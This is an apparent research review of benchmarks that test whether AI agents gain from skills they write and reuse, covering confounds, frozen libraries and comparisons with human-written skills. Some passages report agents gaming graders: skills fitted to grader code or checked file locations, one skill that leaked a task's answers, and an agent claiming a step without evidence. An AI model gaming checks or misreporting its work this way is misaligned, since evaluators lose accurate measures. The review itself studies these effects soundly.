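*ContinualSkillBench* separates the effect of saved skills from that of context and feedback. It has five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. An agent works through the tasks in a stream in order. It sees each task with a list of its skills, does the task, and receives the grader's feedback. It can then create or edit skills before the next task.

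A stream can only test reuse if later tasks require something that can be learned from earlier ones. To build the streams, the researchers took 200 pairs of tasks per stream and asked GPT-5.4 whether practice on each task would help with the other. They used the answers to order the tasks, with easier ones first. Human reviewers agreed with 89% of a sample of 400 of GPT-5.4's judgements.

They then estimated how much reuse was possible by having a different model list the core skills each task needed, without telling it the task's place in the stream. Two people reviewed the lists for 50 tasks and accepted, on average, 92.6% of the listed skills but only 5.2% of decoys taken from other tasks in the same field. By this measure, 69.5% of tasks shared at least one core skill with an earlier task, and earlier tasks had covered 35.5% of the core skills a task needed. A library could therefore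 have helped with many tasks, though most of the skills a typical task needed were new.

The chosen order only slightly increased the overlap in skills between nearby tasks. The previous five tasks covered 25.7% of a task's core skills in that order and 20.4% in a random order, based on another model's judgments of which skills were equivalent.

The main comparison has three conditions:

- Independent: the agent starts every task with no history and with its library reset.
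- Context only: it keeps its history and the feedback, but can't create or edit skills.
- Library: it keeps its history and the feedback, and can also maintain skills.

The researchers ran all three with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 on law, finance and healthcare tasks. Scores range from 0 to 1 and cover the tasks that had valid outputs in every condition.

| Model and field | Independent | Context only | Library |
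| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

In an experiment with only the independent and library conditions, the library would have appeared to cause a gain of 0.113, but the context-only agents gained 0.116. Including the tasks with invalid outputs makes little difference, giving averages of 0.465, 0.569 and 0.568.

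The library still helped with some kinds of output. On questions with one exact answer, it beat context alone in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. On tasks graded by running a program, it won three, tied two and lost one. On open-ended answers, context alone did better in five of the six comparisons. A saved procedure may keep an agent to a strict format but make it rely too heavily on earlier solutions on open-ended tasks.

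These advantages are small, however. Each of the library's five wins in exact-answer score is a difference of one to three tasks. Some of the benefit may also have little to do with the work itself. For example, a healthcare skill that Opus wrote tells the agent to write its output file first and specifies the file's name and location. These instructions help the agent in this benchmark but are unrelated to medicine.

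GPT-4o wrote 384 skills over the five streams and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205. GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of GPT-4o's skills at 5.68 on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's at 7.94. Yet GPT-4o gained nearly as much from working through the streams in order, 0.077 compared with 0.098. If skills were the main cause of the gains, the gap should have been larger, because GPT-4o's library was worse and GPT-4o used it less often. But GPT-4o had no context-only condition, so the experiment didn't directly measure what its skills contributed.

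*SkillBuffBench* (2026) could separate these effects further because it tests every combination of skill access and memory setting. A tester can then see whether skills help more or less when the agent also has memory. But it has only four tasks, with three repeats of each combination, so it can reliably detect only large effects.

### Comparing only the tasks where the agent used a skill

Many agents open a skill on some tasks and not on others. Comparing results between the two groups of tasks can mislead, because an agent may open skills mainly on easy tasks, or mainly when it is struggling. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't. But on the tasks where they retrieved a skill, they did worse than agents with no skills available.

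Pairing each task with a run without skills controls for task difficulty, but choosing which runs to count can still bias the result. Zhang gives an example in which every run has a 50% chance of success and the library has no effect. The agent opens a skill only in runs that succeed, perhaps because it looks for a template once the work is nearly finished. Runs with a skill therefore succeed 100% of the time, while independent runs of the same tasks without a library succeed 50% of the time. The apparent gain of 50 percentage points arises only because the comparison excludes library runs in which the agent didn't open a skill.

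A comparison over all tasks, whether or not the agent opened a skill, avoids this. It measures the effect of having the library, which includes any effect of seeing the skills' names and descriptions. To measure the effect of opening a skill, the tester has to pause the agent just before it opens one, then let it continue several times with the skill and several times without it.

Counting the tasks that a library helped or harmed can also mislead. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task with or without the library, and the tester runs each version three times per task, the library version will succeed less often on about 34% of the tasks by chance. Adding more tasks won't reduce that percentage. Zhang suggests calculating a confidence interval for each task's difference in success rate, and counting a task as clearly harmed only if the whole interval is below zero. More runs per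 task make the intervals narrower.

### Whether a library can pay off later

Zhang also defends comparisons that don't match budgets, because someone deciding whether to switch on a skill module wants to know what the whole package will do, including its extra computation. That is a reasonable way to choose a product, but it doesn't show that reuse caused the result. A buyer who could spend the same money on extra attempts still needs a comparison with matched budgets.

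A better objection to the negative results is that the experiments include the effort of creating a library but end too soon for reuse to make up for it. Peng and colleagues had agents write skills and use them in a single fresh run. With MiniMax-M2.7, writing skills after a first attempt raised the score from 91.0% to 94.5%, but the whole process used nearly four times as many tokens as solving the tasks directly. Over a longer series of tasks, writing the skills would account for fewer tokens per task.

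Reusing a skill recovers the cost of building it only if each use is cheaper than working without the skill, or sufficiently more successful. Building AgentOptimizer's geometry library with GPT-4o cost $9.70. The test problems then cost more with the library ($1.52) than without it ($1.28), because the model had to read the function descriptions. More problems would have increased the difference in total cost.

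Other skills do reduce token use. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), input tokens made up over 97% of the cost of solving tasks. Skills written by agents added text to the input but often reduced its total, because the agents finished in fewer turns and had less history to reread. SkillCraft's results also suggest that moving work into scripts can save tokens. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, writing skills took a median of 364,000 tokens per task, and using them soon saved as many. But this covers only the 47 tasks for which the agent wrote a usable skill. A full account would include the tokens it spent on the failures.

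A library could also use fewer tokens than context alone, even if the two are equally successful. An agent that keeps its whole history may have to reread a great deal of text by the hundredth task, whereas a skill can be a page long. *ContinualSkillBench*'s scores measure success, so they can't show whether a library saves tokens. To find out, a tester would run both conditions on a much longer stream of tasks and plot running totals of tasks solved and tokens used, including the tokens used to write skills.

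The result may depend on whether the tester measures budgets in tokens or money. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), agents used about 47,500 tokens per task with or without a skill, but the average task cost $0.0062 with one and $0.0078 without. The provider charges less for input it has recently processed and stored, and agents with a skill benefited more from this discount. At full price, tasks would have cost almost the same with or without a skill. A tester should choose the unit for matching budgets before seeing the results, and report both tokens and money.

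## Testing saved procedures on tasks that have changed

Suppose the agent notices on the first supplier invoice that its extract_amount skill has returned the total before tax. It edits the skill to look for "Amount due" and gets the other invoices right. The agent adapted well, but its success on those invoices isn't evidence that the procedure from the expense task carried over, because the agent improved that procedure during the test.

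Testers can freeze the skill library so that every test task starts with the same saved skills. The agent first works through a set of learning tasks, saving and editing skills as it likes. The tester then makes the library read-only and gives the agent new tasks, as in SkillCraft's tests of transfer between difficulty levels. The agent can still work around a bad skill within one task, but it can't save the fix for later tasks. A control run without a library shows how many of the test tasks the agent solves without saved skills.

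Freezing the library doesn't help if the developers have already tuned it to the test. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot agents, compares systems on two further safeguards. One is to draw the test layouts only after freezing the library. The other is a control that separates learning from selection, which is needed because a developer who generates ten libraries and keeps the highest-scoring one will usually report an improvement, even if all ten are equally good.

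### How SkillEvolBench works

Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolBench*, built a large test around a frozen library. It has 180 tasks in six kinds of work: fixing code, calling web services, processing data, converting documents, synthesising research, and handling email and schedules. Each kind of work has five families, and the six tasks in a family all need the same underlying procedure. This is the family about missing values in data:

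| Role | Task | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning, basic | Average order amount | Some amounts are missing |
| Learning, enriched | Sales totals by region | Grouping the rows can silently drop those with no region |
| Learning, variant | Employee statistics | Stand-in numbers mark the missing values |
| Test, changed context | Conversion rates by sales channel | Nothing in the request points to the missing values, which affect a denominator |
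| Test, tempting shortcut | Temperature analysis | Filling the gaps with zeros runs without an error but distorts the results |
| Test, combination | Product inventory from several sources | The agent also has to match up the sources' keys |

After a learning task, a separate model call receives a summary of the trajectory and the grader's feedback. It can write a skill, revise one or leave the library unchanged. When the agent has finished all the learning tasks for one kind of work, the library is frozen, and the agent uses it to take the test tasks and then replay the learning tasks. The next kind of work starts with a new library.

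The benchmark has two controls. In one, the agent has no skills or records. In the other, the raw-trajectory control, the agent gets records of its earlier attempts at learning tasks from the same family instead of skills distilled from them. If a skill captures everything useful in those attempts, it should help at least as much as the records.

### Better on the old tasks, worse on the new ones

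Lei and colleagues ran ten models in three harnesses. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show most clearly why a test needs new tasks. In the condition below, the model started with no skills, wrote some after the basic task in each family, and revised them after later failures.

| Tasks | No skills | Own skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning, first attempt | 35 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
| Learning, replayed with the final library | not run | 44 of 90 |
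| Test, changed context | 14 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Test, tempting shortcut | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Test, combination | 9 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Lei and colleagues report this as a gain of 10.0 percentage points on replay and a loss of 5.6 on the frozen test. The replay comparison favors Opus because it sets Opus's second attempt against the first attempt of the agent without skills, which never replayed its tasks. On replay, Opus solved only four more tasks than on its first attempts. Opus had also written its skills after seeing the grader's feedback on the same tasks, so even a real gain could come from fixes that work only on those tasks.

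The loss on the frozen test is uncertain too. Each test role has 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points, and many of the differences in the study are one or two tasks. Opus solved five fewer test tasks with its skills. The evidence for a real loss would be strongest if Opus failed five tasks it had solved without the skills and solved no new ones, but a split that uneven would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. If it lost eight tasks and gained three, chance would be a much more plausible explanation. Lei and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals in the paper or its appendices.

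Averages over the ten models are more informative, since they are based on 300 attempts for each test role and 900 for the whole frozen test:

| Condition | Changed context | Shortcut | Combination | Whole frozen test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skills | 38.3% | 43.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Own skills, revised after failures | 37.0% | 38.3% | 21.0% | 32.1% |
| Own skills, revised after every learning task | 40.7% | 41.0% | 23.7% | 35.1% |
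| Raw trajectories | 42.3% | 44.7% | 25.7% | 37.6% |

Raw trajectories did best in every column. They beat having no skills by 2.9 points, or 26 of the 900 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 7.3 points, so this lead could be chance. Their 5.4-point lead over skills revised only after failures is less likely to be chance, with an interval of about 1 to 10. These intervals are rough because all ten models attempted the same 90 test tasks. Comparing the conditions task by task would be better.

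Agents with their own skills did worse on the shortcut tasks than agents without them, whichever way they revised the skills, possibly because a written procedure gives the agent a default to follow when it should be suspicious. The differences were 3 to 5 points, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

The combination tasks in email and scheduling couldn't have shown a difference between conditions, because average success on them was zero in every condition. The gap between the easiest and hardest kinds of work was 42.1 points, while the gap between the best and worst conditions was only 5.4 points.

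### Bigger libraries

Lei and colleagues tested whether the skills were too short by requiring every revision to add or update a script, a reference document or a template. The libraries grew, but average success on the frozen test was 1.1 points lower than with no skills. Without this requirement, the same update policy had raised it by 0.4 points. Opus 4.6 solved two more test tasks with its enlarged library than with no skills, while Gemini 3 Flash solved seven fewer.

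A second group, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), found something similar in *SkillEvoReg*. They ran a library from SkillEvolBench through the learning tasks again. The library grew from 30,828 to 36,921 tokens, and success on the frozen test fell from 31.67% to 29.44%. The percentages fit 180 scored attempts, which would mean only four fewer successes.

Nie and colleagues also followed one spreadsheet skill through eight rounds of revision. After each round, they tested it on 40 familiar-looking workbooks and on 40 with a different structure, such as several linked sheets. Success on the differently structured workbooks was between 35% and 40% in every round except the fourth, when it reached 46.67%. They interpret the later fall to 37.50% as overfitting, but that fall depends heavily on the one peak. From the first round to the last, the skill became almost five times as long, while success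 barely changed on either set. It is safer to conclude that nearly all the benefit came from the first round.

### Does distilling an episode lose useful detail?

Lei and colleagues conclude that when a model turns a trajectory into a general procedure, it discards cues that agents later need.

The skills helped agents less than the "raw" trajectories did, even though the model that wrote the skills had more evidence than the agents given those trajectories. The "raw" trajectories are actually shortened. A program keeps the first four and last eight events of each attempt, along with events that mention errors or test results. It removes the model's reasoning and cuts each record off at about 8,000 tokens. The model that writes the skills gets a fuller version with more events and the reasoning included.

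However, the two conditions differ in other ways. An agent in the raw-trajectory control automatically receives up to three records from the right family. An agent with skills must recognise which skill applies from a library covering five families, and the changed-context tasks are designed to make that hard. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well the agent finds the right skill rather than from what the skill contains. The records can also total about 24,000 tokens, whereas the instructions for writing skills recommend keeping the main text under 5,000.

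The instructions also forbid the writer from including task-specific answers or a log of any one attempt, so some loss of detail is deliberate. This is sensible for a library that has to last, but related tasks in a benchmark may share omitted details that would have helped.

Missing detail may still have been the whole problem, even though adding files to the libraries didn't help. The writer may have saved the wrong details, or the agents may not have opened the files.

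A tester could separate these explanations by adding three conditions:

- The agent gets the right skill in its prompt, without having to find it. If it now does as well as with trajectories, the problem was finding the skill.
- The agent gets that skill and the trajectories. If it does better than with the skill alone, the skill left out something useful.
- The agent gets equally long trajectories from another family. If these help as much as the right ones, the benefit has little to do with the procedure.

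### When the website changes and the task doesn't

A saved procedure can also stop working when its environment changes. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) had agents learn skills on one version of a website and then gave them the same tasks on another version or theme. Agent Skill Induction, which saves routines as Python functions, succeeded on 53.7% of tasks on the original sites and 41.8% on the changed ones. When pop-ups also blocked the agents' clicks, success fell to 15.8%.

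Broken skills can't explain the 12-point fall, because the agents rarely called skills on the changed sites. They made 0.10 skill calls per task, and about 14% of those calls failed, which is roughly one failed call for every 70 tasks. Calling skills less often than before may account for some of the fall, but most of it probably happened because the changed sites were harder to use. The main comparison doesn't include an agent without skills, which would have shown how much harder they were.

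In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the library frozen and changed only how the agent chose its next action, by checking which candidate actions the current page allowed. Average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3%, so a frozen-library score also depends on the harness.

### Robots that reuse their own skills

Two robot studies from late 2026 use newer models than SkillEvolBench. In both, the agent controls a robot by writing code.

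In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents save skills after completing ten simulated household tasks, such as putting two cans in a basket. The agents then repeated each task from four new starting positions. Because the agents could reset the scene and try again, the table shows success on the first try. The times in the table are averages over all runs, including failures.

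| Model | First-try success, without → with skills | Average minutes, without → with skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% → 97.5% | 18.5 → 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% → 52.5% | 94.5 → 35.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 85.0% → 97.5% | 34.8 → 12.5 |
| Opus 5 | 60.0% → 80.0% | 80.9 → 22.3 |

These are large gains, but the tasks changed only in their starting positions. The times also leave out the exploration that produced the skills. The skills contain full records of earlier runs alongside the instructions and code, so the study can't show whether the instructions and code alone would have been enough.

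On real robots, GPT-6 Astra's success rate across 12 tasks rose from 85.8% to 94.2% with saved skills, but its success at removing a string from a needle fell from seven of ten attempts to five.

Skills from other tasks had mixed effects. In the results above, agents could choose up to three skills, and they always included the one from the same task. Sol succeeded on the first try in 27 of 40 runs when it had only that skill, but in 21 when it could add others. Opus succeeded in 27 with only that skill and 32 when it could add others.

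In the hardest test, the agent had only a skill from a different task. Sol's first-try successes rose from 15 to 22 of 50, while Opus's fell from 30 to 28. Both finished sooner on average, with Opus's time falling from 77.0 to 43.5 minutes. The paired tasks were often closely related, though, such as putting cans in a basket and putting cheese and butter in a basket.

### Learning the grader instead of the task

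*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi et al., 2026) tested whether a robot's library contains knowledge of the task or only of the program that grades it. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot, and Claude Opus 5.5 revised the library over five rounds of practice. The researchers then froze the library and tested it on 20 new layouts per task. The learner saw only whether each attempt had succeeded in one condition, and also read the grader's code in the other.

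On 16 of the tasks, the grader's rules didn't match the instruction. For example, the rules for one task required the robot to press a blue button exactly twice at particular points, which was not in the instruction. On these tasks, libraries from the learner that read the code scored 51.6%, compared with 27.8% for the others. This advantage disappeared when Huang and colleagues judged the same attempts with rules rewritten to fit the instructions, which gave scores of 45.0% and 47.2%, respectively.

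In the expense example, a skill that puts the total in cell F20 because the grader checks that cell doesn't encode anything about expenses. Freezing the library can't reveal this problem, because the grader stays the same too. A tester should therefore change the tasks and, where the instruction allows it, the grading rules.

Huang and colleagues next combined the lessons from ten tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark into one library per condition and tested both libraries on new tasks. They also built libraries from other tasks in a second benchmark, RoboCasa365, which simulates household kitchens.

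| New tasks | Source of the library | Empty library | Learner saw only success | Learner also read the grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboDojo | RoboDojo | 65 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 71 of 200 |
| LIBERO-PRO (tabletop tasks) | RoboDojo | 45 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | 22 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| RoboCasa365 | RoboCasa365 | 22 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 29 of 100 |

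The agent never called a skill from the RoboDojo libraries in 200 attempts on RoboCasa365. With libraries built on RoboCasa365, it called skills in 158 of 200 attempts. With the better of those libraries, it solved 11 more tasks out of 100 than with the empty one, but the rough 95% interval of −1 to 23 includes zero. On LIBERO-PRO, scores with the same library differed more between two halves of the test than scores with different libraries differed from one another.

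Counting skill calls also misses part of a library's effect, because the libraries contain both code that the agent can call and written rules that are always in its prompt. On the new RoboDojo tasks, agents with the success-only library called a skill in only 5% of attempts, yet they solved 15 more tasks than agents with an empty library. Most of that gain probably came from the rules.

One library had a rule to open the gripper fully whenever the agent moved without holding anything. With this rule in its prompt, the agent explicitly opened the gripper on 91% of such moves, up from 35%. On a task that required picking up a thin disc, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts instead of 14. The other library had a rule to re-measure positions to within a millimetre before acting. On a task with test tubes, the agent used so many of its 500 permitted actions on measuring that its successes fell from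 12 to 6.

### What the old and new tasks have to share

Huang and colleagues suggest that experience transfers when both sets of tasks are difficult for the same reason. Within RoboDojo, the robot, the table and the cameras stay the same, so a rule about the gripper remains useful. The RoboCasa365 tasks mostly involve doors, knobs, drawers and racks, and the robot has to move its base to reach them. The RoboDojo libraries contained no experience of this kind. They covered grasping and placing objects, but the agent could already do both.

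This explanation comes from inspecting the libraries and the agent's actions after the fact, so it still needs a direct test. It would also explain the SkillEvolBench results. The tasks in each family share a procedure, but many of these procedures are standard practice, such as retrying a failed web request or checking column types before merging tables, and probably appear many times in a model's training data. A skill that restates them adds little, whereas a record of an earlier attempt may contain local details absent from that data.

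A saved skill can fail on a new task that shares the same difficulty if the skill's assumptions no longer hold. The RoboDojo libraries relied on measurements accurate to a millimetre, but on RoboCasa365 the measured height of an object could be off by 2 to 8 centimetres. To reuse a skill, the agent also has to recognise that it applies.

A tester can check the explanation by changing the difficulty and the appearance of the tasks separately. Suppose the agent's skill explains how to tell the sum before tax from the amount due. One folder contains invoices in a new language and layout that still show both figures. Another contains blurred scans of invoices that keep the old language and layout but show only one figure. If the skill's usefulness depends on a shared difficulty, the skill should help with the first folder and not the second. The tester should also run the agent without the skill,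 because if the agent already gets the first folder right, the skill can't improve the result.

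## Comparing procedures written by agents with procedures written by people

If an agent does no better with its own skills than without them, it may be bad at writing skills or bad at using them. To find out which, the tester runs the same tasks with no skills, with skills the agent wrote and, as a control, with skills a person wrote, loading both sets of skills in the same way. Suppose the agent handles 40% of invoice folders correctly without a skill, 40% with its own extract_amount and 65% with the accountant's version. The agent can evidently use a good procedure, so its weakness is in writing one.

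A procedure file written by an accountant may be better than an agent's only because the accountant knows more about invoices. The agent may have picked out the same part of the task but lacked those facts. The fairest control gives the person the same learning tasks as the agent and hides the test tasks and the grader from both. The published comparisons don't do all of this.

### SkillsBench

Li, Chen and colleagues published a first comparison, *SkillsBench*, in February 2026 and have since revised it. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields. Each task comes with one or more curated skills, which people selected and reviewed, and a test script that grades the result. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the curated skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%. On a task about flood risk, for example, agents without skills tried methods such as simple thresholds and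 succeeded 1.9% of the time. The curated skill names the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies, and agents given this skill succeeded 68.5% of the time.

For three of the combinations, the researchers also tested skills that agents wrote. Each test used two separate sessions. In the creator session, an agent reads the task, explores its environment and writes skills using Anthropic's skill-writing guide. Its instructions forbid it to solve the task. In the solver session, a fresh agent gets the original task and those skills, but none of the creator's reasoning.

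| Condition | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skills | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written skills | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Curated skills | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Between 1% and 3% of the runs with self-written skills are missing, too few to explain the losses.

The comparison favours the curated skills. Contributors had to submit tasks that skills make significantly easier, but nobody chose the tasks for how well an agent could write skills for them. On the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues also found skills that specify details such as the exact file format the grader checks.

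In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched 37,596 skills from two public marketplaces for substitutes for the skills in SkillsBench, using the 23 tasks that come with a single skill. Across three combinations of model and harness, agents passed 57 of 207 runs with no skill, 67 with the marketplace skill ranked most relevant, and 78 with the benchmark's own skill. The 11-run gap between the two kinds of skill could be due to chance, but it suggests that a skill written without the task in mind may bring only about half the benefit. Marketplace skills are a more realistic standard than the benchmark's own for judging skills written by agents.

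### Why the self-written skills did so badly

Li and colleagues read a small number of runs, chosen for their extreme results, and found several different problems.

In 10 of the 12 runs inspected with Codex and Gemini CLI, there was no sign that the solver had opened the skills. But an unopened file can't do much harm, so this doesn't explain why both combinations scored more than 11 points below agents that had no skills. Either the skills that agents did open were very damaging, or something else about the runs differed.

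In Claude Code, the creator and solver worked one after the other in the same sandbox, and writing the procedure could use up the run before the solver finished. On a task that involved exporting a 3D model, the creator made a correct file and checked it, but left the file in a temporary folder because the creator wasn't supposed to solve the task. The run ended before the solver had produced anything.

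Some skills stated errors as fact. One skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object states that the coordinates are in millimetres and converts them. Both solver runs used its script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warns against assuming millimetres. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens this example.

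The clearest success for a self-written skill came on a task about web pages whose layout jumps around, where it always worked and the curated skill never did. This isn't evidence of a reusable part either, because the skill file gave the answers to that one task. Its creator had written it inside the sandbox where the solver's work would be graded, and had listed the faulty components by name along with every page element the grader inspects.

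### What changed after the February version

The first version reported an average change of −1.3 points for self-written skills across five combinations, mostly of Claude models with Claude Code. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.2 in Codex, which lost 5.6 points. Opus 4.6 gained 1.4, and the others moved by about 2 points or less.

In the February version, the researchers asked an agent to write down useful procedures and then solve the task with its own reasoning still in context. The current version puts the solver in a new session, where it has to find the procedures and rely on what they contain. This is a better test of a saved procedure, because an agent that reuses one later won't remember writing it. The models, most of the harness details and some of the tasks also changed, so the larger losses in the current version don't show that newer models write worse procedures.

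In both versions, the agent has to write the procedure before it has tried the task. A person who had never processed an expense report would probably also write a poor guide to processing one.

### Skills written after an attempt that worked

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, the agent writes skills after attempting the tasks. It first tries each of 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills. If this yields a usable trajectory, it turns that trajectory into a skill, then attempts the same task five more times with the skill loaded. It produced skills for 47 tasks. On those, it scored 85.24% with its own skills and 81.17% with human-written ones, so the agent's skills appear to be better here.

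The overall score for self-written skills counts the other 28 tasks as zero. The agent's average score on those tasks in the other conditions can be calculated from the published averages. With human skills, for instance, it must have been (75 × 59.67 − 47 × 81.17) / 28, or about 24%.

| Tasks | No skills | Own skills | Human skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 with a self-written skill | 74.9% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
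| 28 without one | about 0% | counted as 0% | about 24% |
| All 75 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

Scoring a task as zero when the agent wrote no skill for it barely lowers the agent's result, because it scored about zero on those tasks without skills. The agent wrote skills only for tasks it could already solve at least some of the time. Skills written by people added 12.7 points overall, and 8.8 of those came from the 28 tasks for which the agent had no skill.

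The 4-point lead on the other 47 tasks is also uncertain. With five runs per task, a rough 95% interval is about −3 to 11 points. Codex and Claude Code, both running GPT-5.5, scored 1 to 2 points lower with their own skills than with skills written by people.

The bigger problem is that each skill was tested on the task it came from, as in SkillEvolBench's replays. The researchers inspected all 50 skill packages and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or number ranges from the original run.

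The skills did make occasional successes reliable. The agent filled in a spreadsheet of weighted national incomes correctly in one run out of five without a skill and in all five with one. This helps someone who repeats the same job, but it isn't transfer to new tasks. On a heating-control task, however, the skill preserved a calibration routine that had suited one noisy simulation, and success fell from 80% to 20%.

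MUSE-Autoskill's skills also helped an agent that hadn't written them. On the 47 tasks, Hermes, another agent running on GPT-5.5, scored 59.0% without skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with MUSE-Autoskill's. With skills written by Codex, its overall score was about the same as with none. MUSE-Autoskill and Codex used the same underlying model, so the difference between their skills must come from how each system gets the model to write them.

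### New instances of the same task

*SkillLearnBench* shows a skill's writer one instance of a task, then tests the skill on all instances of that task with a fixed solver, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instances differ in their data, numbers or wording but need the same procedure, so the benchmark tests whether a skill works beyond the example it was written from. It has 100 instances across 20 tasks, 17 of which are adapted from SkillsBench.

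The researchers compared four ways of writing a skill:

- One-shot: the model writes the skill straight from the task.
- Self-feedback: it tries the task with its skill, reads back over the attempt and revises.
- Teacher feedback: after a failed attempt, it questions a second model that can see the human-written skills and gives hints without revealing them.
- Skill creator: it follows a version of Anthropic's skill-writing procedure, which includes looking for edge cases and running automated checks.

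The results are averages over six models as writers. The last column is the share of the supplied skills that the solver used.

| Source of the skill | Success | Skills used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 10.2% | – |
| One-shot | 30.4% | 71.0% |
| Self-feedback | 31.1% | 66.9% |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5% | 60.2% |
| Skill creator | 27.3% | 84.5% |
| Human | 74.5% | 87.7% |

All four methods improve on having no skill, but none closes half the gap to the human result. The best pairing of writer and method, Sonnet 4.6 with one-shot, reached 38.8%. Solvers opened the skill-creator files nearly as often as the human ones but did much worse, so unopened files can't be the main reason for the skill-creator results.

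Overfitting can't explain this either, since the skills worked about as well on the instance the writer had seen as on the others. The skills seem to leave out something that every instance needs. Showing the writer more instances didn't fix this. In one category of three tasks, one-shot success with Sonnet as the writer fell from 56.7% with one example to 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. The researchers suggest that the writer dropped concrete details to make the skill fit every example, though three tasks are limited evidence.

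Part of the gap between agent-written and human-written skills comes from how the instances were selected, as in SkillsBench. The researchers kept only instances that an agent usually failed without a skill and that an agent had solved at least once with the human-written one. But the gap also appears with a stronger system, MUSE-Autoskill, which solved 43 of the benchmark's 100 instances without skills, 48 with its own skills and 72 with human-written ones.

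### Do agents follow the skills they load?

A low score with a good skill could mean that the agent read it and then did something else. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, score this separately from whether the task succeeded. For each task, they list the key steps in the right skill and give each step k a weight w. The following score is

Σ wₖcₖmₖ / Σ wₖ,

where cₖ is 0, 0.5 or 1 for how far the agent completed the step, and mₖ is 1 if the trajectory shows visible evidence of it and 0 if not. Suppose extract_amount has three steps: find the amount due, with a weight of 2, then note the currency and date, and report unreadable documents, with a weight of 1 each. An agent finds the amount, notes the currency but not the date, and claims without any trace in the log to have checked for unreadable documents. It scores (2 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.63.

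Other scores measure whether the agent picked the right skills, whether it did dependent steps in order and passed the results along, and whether it ran the checks the skill requires. In the hardest condition, the library also contains five distractors, three of which look relevant but don't apply.

| Model | Success: no skills → right skills → with distractors | Following: right skills → with distractors |
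| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 18% → 88% → 80% | 86.5% → 77.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24% → 80% → 76% | 80.0% → 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% → 72% → 70% | 72.6% → 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16% → 66% → 54% | 84.2% → 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% → 32% → 26% | 40.1% → 39.6% |

The success rates are consistent with a set of 50 tasks, which would make Opus's drop with distractors four tasks. Zhu and colleagues chose tasks on which skills make a large difference, which inflates the gains. Even so, the strong models can clearly use a good procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out only about 40% of the weighted steps when given only the right skills, so a model like that is also weak at using skills.

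Agents that follow a skill more closely don't always solve more tasks. With the right skills, Kimi followed more of the steps than Gemini but solved fewer tasks. The study also doesn't report how many of the same steps agents take without skills. As with plans, the agent would probably have taken some of them anyway.

Cheng and colleagues measure a skill's utility as the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. They read trajectories to see what agents followed, skipped or adapted, but they don't score how well agents followed the skills. Their agents got an explicit instruction to use the skills, so the gains include the effect of that instruction. With the benchmark's skills, all nine combinations of three models and three harnesses improved, by 4.6 to 19.5 points.

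On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. This is only weak evidence that a skill has to suit its user, because with three runs per condition, chance alone can produce such mixed results. If a skill had no effect on tasks that every combination solves half the time, about 95% of those tasks would still show at least one gain and one loss among the nine combinations.

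The trajectories are more convincing. The skill for an exam-scheduling task recommends integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek in Codex solved the task in all three runs without the skill but ran out of time in all three runs with it. In one of those, it spent a long time trying to debug the solver. GPT-5.5, given the same skill, also had trouble with its solver in one run, but it passed by switching to a simpler method that the task allowed. A human-written procedure can therefore be correct but too difficult for the agent to carry out.

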